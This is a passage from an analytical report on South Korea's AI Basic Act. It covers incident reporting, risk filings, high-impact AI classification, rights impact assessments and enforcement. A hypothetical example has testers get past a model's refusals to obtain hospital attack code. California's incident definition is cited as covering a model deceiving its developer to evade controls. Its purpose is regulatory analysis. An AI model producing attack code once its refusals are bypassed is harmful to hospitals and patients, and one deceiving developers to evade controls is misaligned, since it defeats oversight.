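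| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | 72 hours | None |

BSA's comparison with the EU is imperfect because the 15-day rule covers high-risk systems such as recruitment software. For the largest general-purpose models, the EU's Act requires a report "without undue delay" but doesn't specify a number of days.

Within 24 hours, a company only has to tell MSIT that an incident has occurred, so BSA's argument that this deadline takes staff away from dealing with the emergency is not very convincing. The 15-day deadline is harder to defend, because engineers often cannot explain within two weeks why a large model behaved as it did, and a company under pressure may submit the first plausible cause it finds. MSIT could accept an interim finding on day 15 and a full explanation later.

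BSA is also right that the draft is vague about when the reporting period starts. A company may suspect an incident on Monday, think it probable on Wednesday and confirm it on Friday, and the draft does not specify which day counts. BSA would start the period at confirmation, but a company could then gain time by investigating slowly. Reasonable suspicion would be a better starting point, provided that companies could withdraw mistaken reports.

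The trade group warns that companies might assess fewer risks so that they have fewer incidents to report. The draft's wording gives them little reason to, because harm to a person's life, body or rights is an incident once it occurs, whether or not the company listed that harm in its assessment. But a company is unlikely to notice a kind of incident it never thought to monitor.

### Filing the results with MSIT

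The Act requires developers to submit the results of their safety work to MSIT. According to Eichen, under the January rules a developer files documents on its risk management and incident system within three months of determining that a model meets the criteria. It files again within one month if a modification increases the risk or if it discovers a new risk. Baker Botts found the same two deadlines in the draft notice of September 2025, along with a yearly submission that Eichen does not mention. If MSIT still intends to put these deadlines in the notice, only the guideline sets them for now.

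The three months run from the date a developer determines that its model is covered, not from release, and the published accounts of the rules include no requirement to file before releasing a model. A company that made this determination on launch day could have millions of users for three months before MSIT received the first document. The filing gives the ministry information about a model already in use and is not a licence to release it.

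### An example: a model that learns to attack computer networks

Suppose a developer determines on 1 February 2027 that its model is high-performance AI. It files its first documents by 1 May. On 3 May it releases an update that makes the model better at programming, and on 10 May its red team finds that the updated model can discover an unknown flaw in hospital software and write a working attack.

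The team records this as a risk of misuse. The model usually refuses to help with attacks, but the testers get past its refusals in 30 of 1,000 attempts. The independent assessors rate the severity as very high because an attack could cut off a hospital's access to its records. They rate manageability as low because the developer cannot undo an attack once a user has the code.

The assessors rate the likelihood as high too, even though the failure rate is only 3%, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 3% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.97^100, or about 95%.

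A risk this serious needs approval from senior managers. They agree to add a filter that blocks requests for attack code and to restrict the strongest programming features to customers whose identity the company has checked. The assessors then repeat the test and find that one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is now 1 − 0.999^100, or about 10%. The assessors record the result, and the managers decide to keep the model on sale.

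The company must now notify MSIT within a month. The deadline is 10 June if the month runs from the discovery, or 3 June if it runs from the update that raised the risk, so a cautious company would file by 3 June. The filing covers the finding, both rounds of tests and the safeguards.

At 9 a.m. on 20 June, a hospital tells the company that a customer has used the model to break into the hospital's network. The company's first incident report is due by 9 a.m. on 21 June. If the company files it on 21 June, the report on its initial response is due by 28 June and the report on the outcome by 6 July.

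The developer might dispute that this was a reportable incident. Under the draft notice, an incident must result from "a malfunction of an AI or a similar cause", and the model did what the customer wanted. MSIT could reply that the filter's failure was a malfunction of the system, even if the model did not malfunction. The guideline's examples cover the case more easily because they include harm from AI outputs. A final notice that kept the draft's wording could make reporting binding but leave it unclear whether developers must report some of the worst cases of misuse. MSIT could avoid this by adding misuse to the definition.

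### Dangerous capabilities and the missing pass mark

The guideline lists broad types of risk rather than particular abilities. Cyberattack skills, for example, fit under "misuse" and "security vulnerabilities". A developer could test thoroughly for fraud, never check whether its model helps with biological weapons, and still say it had looked for misuse. By contrast, the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI names four risks that developers of the largest models should always examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. California's definition of a critical safety incident, which BSA quotes, includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, except in a test designed to provoke this. The South Korean guideline mentions loss of control as an example of an incident, not as a risk to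 assess beforehand.

Any list of capabilities goes out of date, and developers may not look beyond it. MSIT could avoid both problems by treating the named capabilities as a minimum and reviewing them every year. Some lawmakers want to name particular dangers in the Act itself. On 25 June 2026, Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party and eleven other members introduced a bill that would require companies to set the limits of an AI agent's permissions in advance and manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems, as 안 reported. The 3 August bill on designating dangerous models partly responds to cyber threats.

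The example also shows that South Korea sets no maximum level of acceptable risk. The developer reduced the attacker's chance of success from 95% to 10%, and its managers had to decide whether that was low enough. The guideline's approval procedure specifies only how senior the person accepting the remaining risk must be.

### Does the duty reward paperwork?

A critic can argue from this that Article 32 rewards good record-keeping more than safety. A company with experienced compliance lawyers can produce quarterly updates, approval forms and a well-organised incident team for a dangerous model, while a company with a safer model and untidy files may look worse. The procedures also take time from people who could be testing. BSA makes a related complaint that the draft notice would add work and complexity, although its members have an interest in avoiding that work.

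Defenders of the duty can reply that no regulator yet knows how to set a good pass mark. A model's ability to attack networks has no accepted unit of measurement, and a fixed score on today's tests could be meaningless after the next release. A process can adapt to risks that nobody foresaw when the rules were written. Records also change behaviour. Managers who must sign a document accepting a 10% chance of a successful attack may ask for another safeguard first, and they cannot claim after a disaster that nobody told them. Repeated assessment matters most here because its results can show that a safeguard has failed.

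This reply holds only if someone competent reads the documents. If officials only check that every section of a form contains text, the critic is right. MSIT could make empty compliance harder by requiring developers to submit the tests they ran, the raw results and the level of risk at which they would have withdrawn the model. Developers could still choose that level, but would have to do so before seeing the results.

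### Testing by outsiders

Article 32 does not require testing by anyone outside the company. Under the guideline, assessors must be independent of particular departments, and the incident team may bring in outside experts if needed. The Act also offers support for verifying and certifying AI (Article 30 in the Ministry of Science and ICT's contents list), but developers may decline it.

South Korea's AI Safety Institute already evaluates Korean and foreign models, including open-source ones. It had kept the results private since it opened in November 2024, but 이 reported in June 2026 that the institute would gradually begin to publish them. MSIT could compare the published results with developers' filings. If a company reported that its model could not write attack code and the institute found that it could, officials would know what to ask the company about. This works best for open models,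 which the institute can download. For a closed model, the institute has to use the publicly sold version or rely on the developer's cooperation, and neither is certain to show what the model can do without its safeguards.

### Models used only inside the company

A developer may run its most capable model internally for months, for instance to write software or help design the next model. Even if the model never reaches a customer, someone could steal it, or it could damage the company's own systems or break into other people's.

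Article 32 may not apply to a model that a company develops but provides to nobody, because the Act counts a company as a developer only if it provides AI as well as developing it. A bank that screens loan applicants with its own AI is in a similar position.

The Act can arguably also be read more broadly, to cover unreleased models. Large AI companies already sell other models, which makes them developers under the Act, and none of the three conditions for high-performance AI (compute, technology and possible effects) depends on release. The duty also covers the system's entire life, which begins before it goes on sale. On this reading, a company that sells one model would also have to assess an unreleased high-performance model, but a company that sells nothing would still be exempt.

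Even under the narrower reading, the developer would have to cover the training and testing stages once it released the model, but that would be too late to prevent, for example, a theft six months earlier. MSIT could state in the notice that internal use counts as operation and that the three-month filing period starts when training ends. If the ministry thought the word "provides" ruled this out, the National Assembly would have to amend the Act.

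## How South Korea classifies high-impact AI and assesses its effects on rights

Article 32 of the AI Basic Act applies to very few models, if any. Articles 33 to 35 affect many more companies because AI of any size can be high-impact. A start-up's small model can qualify if hospitals or employers rely on it for serious decisions.

MSIT's classification guideline applies the Article 2 definition of high-impact AI in two steps. The system must belong to a listed field, and its possible effect must also be significant. A power company's chatbot that gives out office hours belongs to the energy field, but it is not high-impact because it is unlikely to hurt anyone. A dating app is not high-impact either, even though it may change its users' lives, because matchmaking is not a listed field.

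### The listed fields

Article 2's list of high-impact AI has ten specific entries in CSET's translation. Four cover services that the public's physical safety depends on: energy supply, drinking water, nuclear facilities and transport. Two cover health care services and medical devices. One covers the use of faces, fingerprints and other biometric data in criminal investigations or arrests, and another covers decisions by public bodies on matters such as who qualifies for a service. The other two cover assessments that significantly affect someone's rights and obligations, "such as employment and loan assessments", and the assessment of pupils from early childhood to secondary school.

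An eleventh entry lets the government add fields by decree. The government does not appear to have added any, since MSIT's guideline on operators' duties, *고영향 인공지능 사업자 책무 가이드라인*, lists only the original ten.

Some entries have clear limits. The biometric entry covers police searching for a suspect's face, but not a shop scanning its customers for known thieves. The school entry excludes universities. The entry on jobs and loans is less definite because "such as" introduces examples rather than a complete list, so lawyers disagree about whether it covers insurance pricing.

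### How serious the effect must be

For the second step, under the September 2025 draft guideline, companies were to consider how essential the affected right is and how much the AI increases the risk to it. According to Bae, Kim & Lee's *AI Basic Act Guideline Commentary Series (3)* (2025), they should use measurements where possible, but also consider the system's purpose, context and benefits, and whether society accepts it.

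Weighing an AI system's benefits at this point is strange, because they do not make its effect on human life any less significant. An AI that finds tumours may save thousands of patients and miss the cancer of a few dozen. Its benefits are a good reason to use it, but a hospital would still want someone to check it carefully.

MSIT released the final guideline on 22 January 2026 and revised it a week later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT adopted guideline on standards and examples* (2026). Eichen explains that the guideline has separate criteria for each sector. Whether a medical device counts as high-impact depends on its classification under the Digital Medical Products Act. For judgments about individuals, the company considers whether life or safety is at issue, whether the decision causes a major change in someone's rights, and whether the person could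 recover from the harm.

Choi Kyoungjin, a professor at Gachon University, blames the statute itself for the uncertainty. In Financial News' *Ten Days Before the Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Choi argues that Article 2 confuses high impact with high risk, because it covers AI that may have a significant impact "or pose a risk". An extremely accurate cancer test, for example, has a high impact but a low risk. The wording also leaves it unclear whether a risk has to be serious, so the definition could cover almost any AI in a listed field, since almost all of it carries some risk. The guideline avoids that result by using significance as a criterion throughout, but it cannot change the Act's wording.

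### When a human decision takes a system out of the category

In several sectors, the guidelines generally do not treat an AI system as high-impact if someone with proper authority examines its output in substance and makes the final decision, Eichen writes. The system is more likely to qualify if the review is a formality or the decision rests largely on the output.

This rule makes sense because a recruiter can see that a gap in a CV was parental leave, and a rejected candidate has someone to argue with. But people tend to follow a machine's suggestion even when they believe they are judging for themselves.

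MSIT's impact assessment guideline, *인공지능 영향평가 가이드라인* (2026), includes a sample assessment of a fictional grading service. The AI estimates a 40–70% chance that a university student used AI to write an essay and gives it a C+, which the professor adopts. When the student objects, the professor personally re-marks the essay and raises the grade to a B. The student then complains that the first mark influenced the second. The professor had full authority and did reconsider the essay, but the AI's mark may still have lowered the final grade.

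The lawyer Kang Ji-won raised a similar difficulty at the November 2026 seminar. 김 reports that when staff consult an AI score before deciding on a candidate or a loan, somebody has to establish how much the score influenced the decision, and that Kang wants clearer criteria for doing so.

Companies with high-impact AI must provide for human supervision and keep records of it. A company whose staff already make the decisions is outside that category and has neither duty, so two years later it may have no record of whether staff still make them. Staff who rarely find errors in the system's output may check it less and less. A company that relies on human review to stay outside the category should therefore repeat its classification whenever it cuts staff or its caseload grows.

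### Self-classification and confirmation by MSIT

Article 33 requires a company to decide whether its AI is high-impact before offering it, and Eichen writes that the company must document the result. A company that cannot decide may ask MSIT for confirmation. A company that believes its system is high-impact can start complying without asking.

A request must include a description of the product, an outline of the training data and material showing how the AI is used and what it produces. The draft Decree quoted in the impact assessment guideline directs MSIT to consider the field of use, the seriousness and frequency of possible harm, the company's own review and any advice from an expert committee. MSIT has 30 days to reply and may extend this once by up to 30 days. If the company disagrees, it has 10 days to ask MSIT to reconsider. MSIT must then consult the committee and reply within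 30 days. The full process could take up to 100 days.

MSIT's answer does not bind a court, so a rejected job applicant could still persuade a judge that the employer's system was high-impact after the ministry had decided it was not. Companies also do not have to ask MSIT, so the ministry may never hear of one that wrongly classifies its own system as not high-impact. The classification therefore depends heavily on the honesty and competence of the company, which would have to take on extra duties if its system were high-impact.

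### The duties under Article 34

Article 34 sets five duties for companies that develop or deploy high-impact AI, and the National AI Strategy Committee can add other measures. According to Eichen, the guidelines divide the work between developers and deployers based on what each can control.

| Duty | Developer's part | Deploying operator's part | Can the operator rely on the developer's work? |
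|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management plan | Risks from design, data, training and testing | Risks in actual use, including misuse and complaints | Yes |
| Explanation | Documents on how the system works, its limits and its training data | A procedure through which users can ask for an explanation | Yes |
| User protection | Lawful data, secure design, an emergency stop | Tests in the real setting, objections, redress | Yes |
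| Human supervision | Tools that let people intervene | Trained staff who can pause or override the system | No |
| Records, kept for five years | Its own | Its own | No |

An operator can rely on the developer's work only if it has not significantly changed the system, and it must adapt that work to its own setting. For example, a hospital that treats children cannot use the developer's risk plan unchanged if the triage system was tested on adults.

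As with high-performance AI, an operator that makes a significant change becomes a developer. The guideline on operators' duties applies this rule to companies that build a general-purpose model into a high-impact system. If a start-up turns a large language model into a tool for ranking job applicants, the start-up, rather than the company that trained the model, is the tool's developer.

The duty to explain applies only as far as explanation is technically possible, and companies decide for themselves which matters users need explained. The guideline suggests explaining individual decisions that seriously affect someone's rights and giving a general account of the system for minor outputs. In one of its examples, the operator replies within 60 days of a written request.

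The explanation required under Article 34 may not reach the people an AI system affects, because the article refers to protecting users. The Act distinguishes users, who receive an AI product or service, from affected persons, whose life, safety or rights it significantly affects. In MSIT's example of software for assessing students, the school and its teachers are the users and the student is an affected person. The seller could therefore satisfy the article's wording by giving the explanation to the school, even if the student never sees it.

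Companies must also publish the main points of their first three measures and the name and contact details of the person who supervises the AI. They may leave out trade secrets. Officials and journalists can therefore find a responsible person without an investigation.

The required quality of the measures is less certain. Article 34 obliges companies to take them, but it only allows MSIT to recommend that companies follow the ministerial notice that sets out the details. A company with an inadequate risk plan has departed from a recommendation. To establish a breach of Article 34, MSIT would have to argue that the plan was too inadequate to count as a plan.

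Companies that take equivalent measures under certain other laws count as having complied with Article 34. The law firm Daeryun names the Digital Medical Products Act and the Credit Information Act as examples, so hospitals and lenders may already have taken some of the required measures.

### The rights impact assessment under Article 35

Under Article 35, a company should study its product's possible effects on people's fundamental rights before offering it. MSIT's guideline divides the work into preparation, the assessment itself and follow-up.

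The company starts by describing the product, including how often people will use it and whether they can refuse the AI, object to its result or withdraw. Following a UNESCO method, it then identifies the people the system affects directly, those affected through them, and those nobody would expect to be affected. For a hospital system that allocates treatment, the patient is affected directly, relatives and emergency staff are affected through the patient, and the unexpected group is the wider community, which may lose trust in the hospital.

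Next, the company records how the system collects and analyses data, reaches decisions and receives feedback. It makes no value judgments at this stage. It then uses these facts to write scenarios of what could go wrong, including unlikely ones. The scenarios have to fit the actual use, because the same pattern-recognition technique could miss a dying patient in intensive care or leak private details through a hospital chatbot.

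The company then links each scenario to rights under South Korea's constitution. Almost any AI can affect some of these rights, especially privacy and control over personal data. Others depend on the product. For example, self-driving cars can affect the right to life, and recruitment software can affect the freedom to choose an occupation. Under the guideline, companies should not use human dignity or the pursuit of happiness as separate headings, because these only fill gaps left by more specific rights.

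For each right, the assessor rates the scale of the effect from minor to very high, its duration from short-term to lasting for generations, and its likelihood from low to very high. In the guideline's hospital example, a biased model treats homelessness as a factor in judging urgency, and a patient with a brain haemorrhage waits too long. The sample assessment rates the effect on the right to life as very high in scale, generational in duration and medium in likelihood. The form then lists existing safeguards, such as bias checks and a person who can intervene.

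The company follows up with a plan to reduce the harm, a process for handling complaints and preparations in case the harm still occurs. It should repeat the assessment if the product's main functions or the people affected change substantially. It can do all this itself or pay an outside expert to do it.

Companies are still only required to make an effort to do all of this. The rules set out in detail what an assessment should contain but attach almost no consequences to it. Companies need not send the result to MSIT, publish it or even keep it.

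### Why a company might do the assessment anyway

The Act encourages assessment mainly by requiring public agencies to consider assessed products first when they buy. An agency may ask to see the assessment, so the guideline advises sellers to keep it. But agencies can still buy a cheaper, unassessed product, and a bank that lends to households gains nothing from the rule.

The impact assessment may add only modest work. The guideline on operators' duties suggests using it within the compulsory risk management plan, since both identify harms and ways to reduce them. KISDI, a government research institute, advises companies and plans to provide sample reports.

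Companies that operate abroad can also reuse earlier assessments. The EU's AI Act requires some deployers of high-risk AI to assess its impact on fundamental rights, including the affected groups, the specific harms, human oversight and what happens if things go wrong. Much of this fits the South Korean form. The company would still have to connect the harms with rights in South Korea's constitution and show how it measured them.

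A company certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, would still have work to do to assess how its AI affects people's rights. Certification shows that the company has procedures, but not whom a particular product could harm. ISO/IEC 42005 is more relevant because it covers impact assessments of individual AI systems.

Eichen writes that companies may use such foreign assessments to satisfy Article 35. MSIT is a little more cautious in its guideline, where it accepts them as supporting material but leaves the exact conditions for recognising them until later. A foreign assessment is therefore useful, but South Korean authorities do not yet have to accept it.

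### An example: a bank that screens loan applicants

Suppose a bank receives 9,000 loan applications a month. An AI model recommends approving or refusing each one, and five loan officers make the final decisions. Article 2 names loan assessments, so the system easily meets the first step. At the second step, a refusal can change someone's life, since a family denied a mortgage may lose the home it was about to buy.

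The bank might argue that its officers make the decisions. With 20 working days a month, each officer handles 90 applications a day, or about one every five minutes. They overrule the model in 18 of the 9,000 cases, or 0.2%. This low rate could mean that the model is excellent, or that the officers confirm its results without reviewing them.

To find out, the bank could have the officers decide 500 applications without seeing the model's recommendations. Suppose their decisions differ from the model's in 40 cases, or 8%. At that rate they would disagree with it about 720 times a month, but they disagree only 18 times when they can see the recommendations. The recommendations therefore largely determine the decisions, and the bank should treat the model as high-impact.

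In June 2026 the bank's regulator, the Financial Services Commission (FSC, 2026), issued guidelines under which AI in finance should assist people and remain under human supervision. Staff make the final decision and are responsible for it, according to Shin & Kim's *세종 Financial Regulation Review* (2026), so every bank that follows the guidelines can name a human decision-maker. But the FSC also says that financial companies using high-impact AI must follow the AI Basic Act, which would be pointless if having a person make the final decision always took a system out of the high-impact category.

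For its impact assessment, the bank considers a scenario in which the model has learned from old lending decisions to give lower scores to applicants from one district. Those applicants are affected directly and their families indirectly. People who stop applying because their neighbours were refused might be the group affected unexpectedly. The rights at stake are the right to equality, property rights and control over personal data.

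Tests show that among applicants with similar incomes and repayment records, the model recommends approval for 58% in this district and 70% elsewhere. The bank rates the effect on equality as high in scale, long-term and highly likely. It removes addresses from the data, but this only narrows the gap from 12 percentage points to 5, because an applicant's employer and local branch still partly indicate where they live. The bank therefore has a second officer review every refusal from the district and gives all applicants a way to object.

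MSIT's form would record the first rating and these safeguards, but it has no column for a new rating once the safeguards are in place. It also has no column for how easily the bank could undo the harm, which the UNESCO method also rates. The bank must decide for itself whether a gap of 5 points is acceptable.

### Whether the bank "provides" AI

The example assumes that the bank is covered. Under the reading Kang warned about, a bank that built the model itself could argue that it provides loans, not AI, and so has no duties under Article 34.

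Who has legal duties may depend on how the bank obtained the model. If a software company sells the model to the bank, the company has duties because it provides AI. The bank could be a deploying operator because it uses the AI to offer a service, or just a user, like the school in MSIT's example. If the bank builds the model and keeps it in-house, there is no seller, and on the narrow reading nobody has to manage the risk.

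The narrow reading has some support. The guideline on operators' duties describes an AI service as one that makes AI available for use, and a borrower receives money rather than access to a model. The draft Decree of September 2025 also excused companies from telling people about AI used only for internal business.

The Article 2 entry on loan assessments seems more likely to cover lenders than to exclude them. Lenders do most of these assessments, so the entry would miss many of its obvious targets if it covered only companies that sell the software. The impact assessment guideline also treats a company that offers a service based on its own model as both developer and deploying operator, and lending is a service in the ordinary sense of the word. But guidelines don't bind courts, and a bank facing an expensive claim would have every reason to argue that it isn't covered.

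If the bank won, the applicant might never learn that AI was involved, and 김 reports Kang's warning that people who do not know this cannot easily challenge the result. The Credit Information Act would still offer some protection by letting people request explanations of automated credit evaluations and object to them. The Personal Information Protection Act lets people refuse fully automated decisions that seriously affect them or demand an explanation, though this might not apply if a loan officer was involved. Both laws help applicants who have already been refused and suspect a reason, but they are a poor substitute for the bank checking the model for discrimination before using it.

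The National Assembly could close the gap by defining "deploying operator" to include anyone who uses AI to make a listed decision about another person. MSIT could adopt the same reading in a guideline much sooner, but the guideline would state only the ministry's opinion.

### Is the category too wide or too narrow?

CCIA, an American trade group for technology companies, fears that the category is too wide. In comments on the September 2025 draft, it asked MSIT to cover only AI that a company intends for a listed field. Otherwise, it argued, a general-purpose model could become high-impact because one customer used it in a hospital. It also asked for faster replies about clearly harmless systems, for example within 15 days, or protection from liability for companies that, while waiting for a reply, reasonably judged their system to be outside the category.

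The group asked that operators deploying AI be mainly responsible for the Article 34 duties and the impact assessment, with developers supplying information. It objected to publishing internal risk policies and wanted MSIT to accept equivalent foreign assessments.

It got part of what it sought. The final guidelines treat whoever builds a general-purpose model into a high-impact system as that system's developer, which removes much of the danger to the original developer. In MSIT's example of student assessment, the deploying operator is responsible for the impact assessment. But developers keep their own duties under Article 34, the publication rule remains, and the draft Decree quoted in the January guideline still has the 30-day periods.

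CCIA is right that a hospital knows more than a distant developer about how its staff use a system. But the hospital cannot inspect the training data or redesign a faulty model, so it should not necessarily carry most of the burden. The request for protection during the wait is reasonable if it covers only fines for that period. A company that turns out to be wrong should still have to repair the system and compensate the people it harmed.

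Civil society groups in South Korea, by contrast, complain that the category is too narrow. The list covers hiring but not dismissal or promotion, school marks but not university marks, and police face recognition but not the same technology in a shopping centre. The human-review rule also excludes some systems that are on the list. Lee Hae-min, the lawmaker who proposed the term "high-impact AI", said shortly before the Act passed that the law must protect affected people as well as users, according to Asia Business Daily's *Rep. Lee Haemin, who proposed 'High-Impact AI', says "Regulation must be practical"*. The final Act defines affected persons, but Article 34 gives them little to rely on.

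A longer list would require small companies to write plans for systems that seldom hurt anyone, and would give MSIT more to supervise. But part of the disagreement is about how vague the list is. An insurer that cannot tell whether its pricing model is covered may spend money on needless compliance or leave its customers without protection. 김 reports that some companies are considering their own "medium-risk" category for such products. The government could settle the question for insurance without a vote in the Assembly, by issuing a decree that adds insurance to the list and states how much a system must affect a customer to be covered.

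## Enforcement of the South Korean law and its first year

A developer that never assesses the risks of a high-performance model breaks Article 32 of the AI Basic Act, but MSIT cannot fine it for that alone. The ministry first has to establish the breach and order the company to correct it. Only a company that disobeys the order risks a fine, and the maximum is 30 million won.

### From complaint to fine

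Under Article 40, MSIT can investigate when it discovers or suspects a breach, or receives a report of one. The Future of Privacy Forum lists the duties MSIT may investigate: the labelling of AI output, the safety duties for the largest models, and the measures for high-impact AI. Officials can demand data, enter a company's offices and examine its books, according to Sun Gyoo Kang's 2025 analysis of the Act. The November 2025 draft of the Decree allowed MSIT to skip an investigation if it already had enough evidence or if the complainant had an improper motive.

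If MSIT finds a breach, it can order the company to stop or correct it. Shin & Kim's *National Assembly passes the AI Basic Act* (2024) lists three grounds for a fine under Article 43: failing to tell users in advance that a product runs on AI, failing to appoint a domestic agent, and disobeying an order. Kang, the Future of Privacy Forum and the law firm Bae, Kim & Lee give the same list, which does not include a breach of Article 32.

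The law firm Cooley also lists refusing a government inspection as grounds for a fine. No other account includes this, so it is probably a mistake. If so, a company could refuse an inspection without risking a fine under this Act, and MSIT would need to get evidence elsewhere before it could issue an order.

| Failure | First sanction | If the company disobeys an order |
|---|---|---|
| No advance notice that a product uses high-impact or generative AI (Article 31) | Fine of up to 30 million won | – |
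| No label on AI output (Article 31) | Corrective order | Fine of up to 30 million won |
| No risk assessment of high-performance AI, or no filing (Article 32) | Corrective order | Fine of up to 30 million won |
| No risk management plan for high-impact AI (Article 34) | Corrective order | Fine of up to 30 million won |
| No impact assessment of high-impact AI (Article 35) | None | – |
| No domestic agent (Article 36) | Fine of up to 30 million won | – |

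A company can therefore be fined sooner for leaving a notice off a chatbot than for failing to assess whether its underlying model is dangerous.

Accounts differ on how the law is enforced against companies that never check whether their AI is high-impact. Shin & Kim's guide to the law in force lists a corrective order as the sanction, but the Future of Privacy Forum's list of matters that can be investigated omits the duty to check. The difference may not matter much, because MSIT could investigate the same company for having no risk management plan.

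### Why the size of the fine is only part of the problem

The Act requires some foreign companies with annual revenue of 1 trillion won (about $660 million) to appoint an agent, so that figure is a reasonable lower bound for a large developer's revenue. The maximum fine of 30 million won is 0.003% of that amount, or about 16 minutes of revenue. The biggest American developers earn far more than 1 trillion won a year.

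Choi contrasts the South Korean maximum with EU fines of up to 7% of worldwide annual turnover. That rate applies to banned uses of AI, and South Korea's Act does not ban any uses. For developers of general-purpose models, the EU's percentage limit is 3%. For a company with an annual turnover of 1 trillion won, that is 30 billion won, a thousand times the South Korean maximum.

But a higher maximum fine would change little by itself, because a company that obeys its first order owes no fine. Suppose a proper assessment costs a developer 2 billion won. If the developer skips it and MSIT orders one a year later, the developer can obey and pay the 2 billion won then. If MSIT never investigates, the developer saves the whole sum. Both outcomes are the same whether the maximum fine is 30 million won or 30 billion.

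One argument for letting companies correct violations before punishing them is that much of the Act is vague, and a start-up could misread it in good faith. This argument is weaker for Article 32, which covers a handful of very large companies with their own lawyers. The National Assembly could keep the gentler procedure for disputes about the quality of an assessment but allow immediate fines for companies that file nothing. A failure to file is as easy to establish as a failure to appoint an agent, which is already finable.

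### When a foreign company needs a domestic agent

Orders and inspections are hard to carry out against a company with no office in the country. Article 36 therefore requires some foreign companies to appoint an agent, called a domestic representative in many English texts, with an address in South Korea. The duty applies only to companies that have no address or place of business there themselves. According to the International Trade Administration, any one of these conditions is enough:

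- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won in the previous year
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) in the previous year
- an average of at least one million daily users in South Korea over the last three months of the previous year
- a past fine for disobeying an MSIT order.

Under the second condition, a foreign firm with 12 billion won in AI revenue would need an agent even if its total revenue were far below 1 trillion won. Asia Business Daily named OpenAI and Google as examples of companies that would meet the revenue tests in the September 2025 draft, and reported that the agent could be a law firm.

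The agent files the results of the Article 32 work, asks MSIT to confirm whether a system is high-impact and supports the company's safety measures. If the agent breaks the Act while doing this, the law treats the breach as the company's own. But an agent may know little about the model. South Korea has had a similar problem under its data protection law, which let foreign companies appoint unrelated third parties as agents. One lawmaker complained that compliance was merely formal. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that the Assembly has since changed that law to require a foreign company with a Korean unit to appoint the unit as its agent and supervise it.

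The last condition for needing an agent became narrower during drafting. Under the Ministry of Science and ICT's November 2025 draft, a company also needed an agent if the ministry requested data from it after an incident. Under the final Decree, this condition applies only if the company has already ignored an order and been fined. A small foreign company whose model causes serious harm can therefore go without an agent during the investigation, when one would be most useful to officials.

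### What the grace period covers

Cooley's briefing of 27 January 2026 describes a one-year grace period before MSIT imposes fines. The International Trade Administration describes a grace period of at least a year, during which MSIT generally defers investigations as well as fines.

The difference comes from a change of policy. In its November 2025 press release, MSIT mentioned only fines and said it was still collecting opinions on how the period should work. By the time the Act took effect, it had extended the period to investigations, according to a guide by Shin & Kim that cites two MSIT press releases on the subject. The wider version is current. In one passage Shin & Kim also include corrective orders, which makes sense because an order normally follows an investigation.

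MSIT makes an exception for serious social harm, such as deaths or violations of human rights. Shin & Kim mention the exception only for investigations, while the International Trade Administration says it covers fines too. In either case, the ministry would not normally investigate a developer that had skipped its risk assessment but had not yet hurt anyone. Assessments are meant to find dangers before they cause harm, so the exception does little to help enforce Article 32.

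The duties have applied since 22 January 2026. The grace period is MSIT's decision about how to use its powers, and the ministry could end it without a vote in the Assembly. The earliest end date is 22 January 2027, and MSIT does not appear to have said whether it will extend the period. If MSIT begins full enforcement that day, it may be enforcing Article 32 before the notice on how to comply is final.

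Deferring only the fines would have been better policy. Officials could have visited a few hospitals and lenders, seen how they carried out the duties, and corrected the guidelines. By deferring investigations too, MSIT gave up its best way to learn whether companies were complying.

### What happened in the first year

MSIT does not appear to have published any corrective order, fine or Article 32 filing by early December 2026. This is weak evidence about compliance because the grace period rules out most orders, the government said in January that no model met the criteria for high-performance AI, and developers send their filings to the ministry rather than publishing them.

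Inquiries to the help desk provide better evidence, although only about companies that chose to ask. ETNews reported that the desk had received 461 online inquiries by late September 2026. Of these, 212 (46%) were about transparency and 117 (25%) were about the classification of high-impact AI. The remaining 132 covered all other subjects, including the safety of the largest models.

The transparency rules let a company mark AI output invisibly, with data that only machines can read, but the company must then also tell users at least once in text or speech. Companies complained that this removes most of the benefit of an invisible mark. They also still found it unclear what counts as a "significant" effect under the rules on high-impact AI. Seon Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, told ETNews that the answer depends on one's point of view, and wants the criteria set in a statute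 or binding decree instead of a ministerial notice.

The ministry's budget also suggests that safety is a lower priority than AI capability and infrastructure. *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* (박, 2026) reported in October on figures that Lee Ju-hee, a lawmaker from the governing Democratic Party, obtained from MSIT. The government's plan for 2027 gives MSIT 9.43 trillion won. About 6.15 trillion of this would go to AI capability and infrastructure, including models, computing and data. Safety and trust would receive 27.4 billion won (about $18 million), which has to cover model evaluations, red-team testing, work against deepfakes, and ethics and impact assessments.

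Spending on capability is 224 times spending on safety, up from 36 times in 2024. Safety spending is growing by 36% for 2027 and capability spending by 116%, which implies a ratio of about 140 to 1 in 2026.

These figures somewhat overstate the neglect. A single project to buy servers with graphics processors, the chips that train AI models, accounts for 3.85 trillion won, and testing a model or reading a risk assessment doesn't require that much hardware. Without that project, the ratio would be about 84 to 1. It matters more whether 27.4 billion won pays for enough specialists to judge what a frontier developer submits, but the budget categories are too broad to show this.

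### The amendment bills

Lawmakers introduced nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to 안. Seven had gone to the Assembly's science and ICT committee by 7 August, and two were still open for public comment.

Kim Sung-won of the opposition People Power Party and nine others introduced the 3 August bill, which would let the state designate and manage high-risk models. They argue that advanced models already threaten national security and public safety, while the Act has only general rules on high-impact AI and no adequate system for dangerous models or cyber threats. They understate what Article 32 requires, although a power of designation would let the state cover models below the article's computing threshold. That power would still achieve little against a determined company if the only penalty were 30 million won for disobeying an order.

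The bill of 25 June would require companies to limit in advance what AI agents, which carry out tasks in other software, may do. For example, an operator might let an agent read a customer's email but not send any. This duty would be easier to check than a general duty to assess risk, because an inspector can compare the written permissions with what the agent can actually do.

Another bill, from Jeon Jong-deok of the Progressive Party and ten others, would extend the high-impact category to AI that strongly influences how employers place workers, allocate tasks and manage staff. This would partly meet civil society's complaint that, in employment, the list covers only hiring. A bill of 21 July would require public bodies to carry out a security review before using AI. Two more bills would change the labelling duties. One would exempt simple edits such as colour correction, and the other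 would make developers responsible for machine-readable marks and service providers responsible for visible ones.

None of the nine, as 안 describes them, would raise the maximum fine or make a breach of Article 32 directly finable.

### The decision of November 2026

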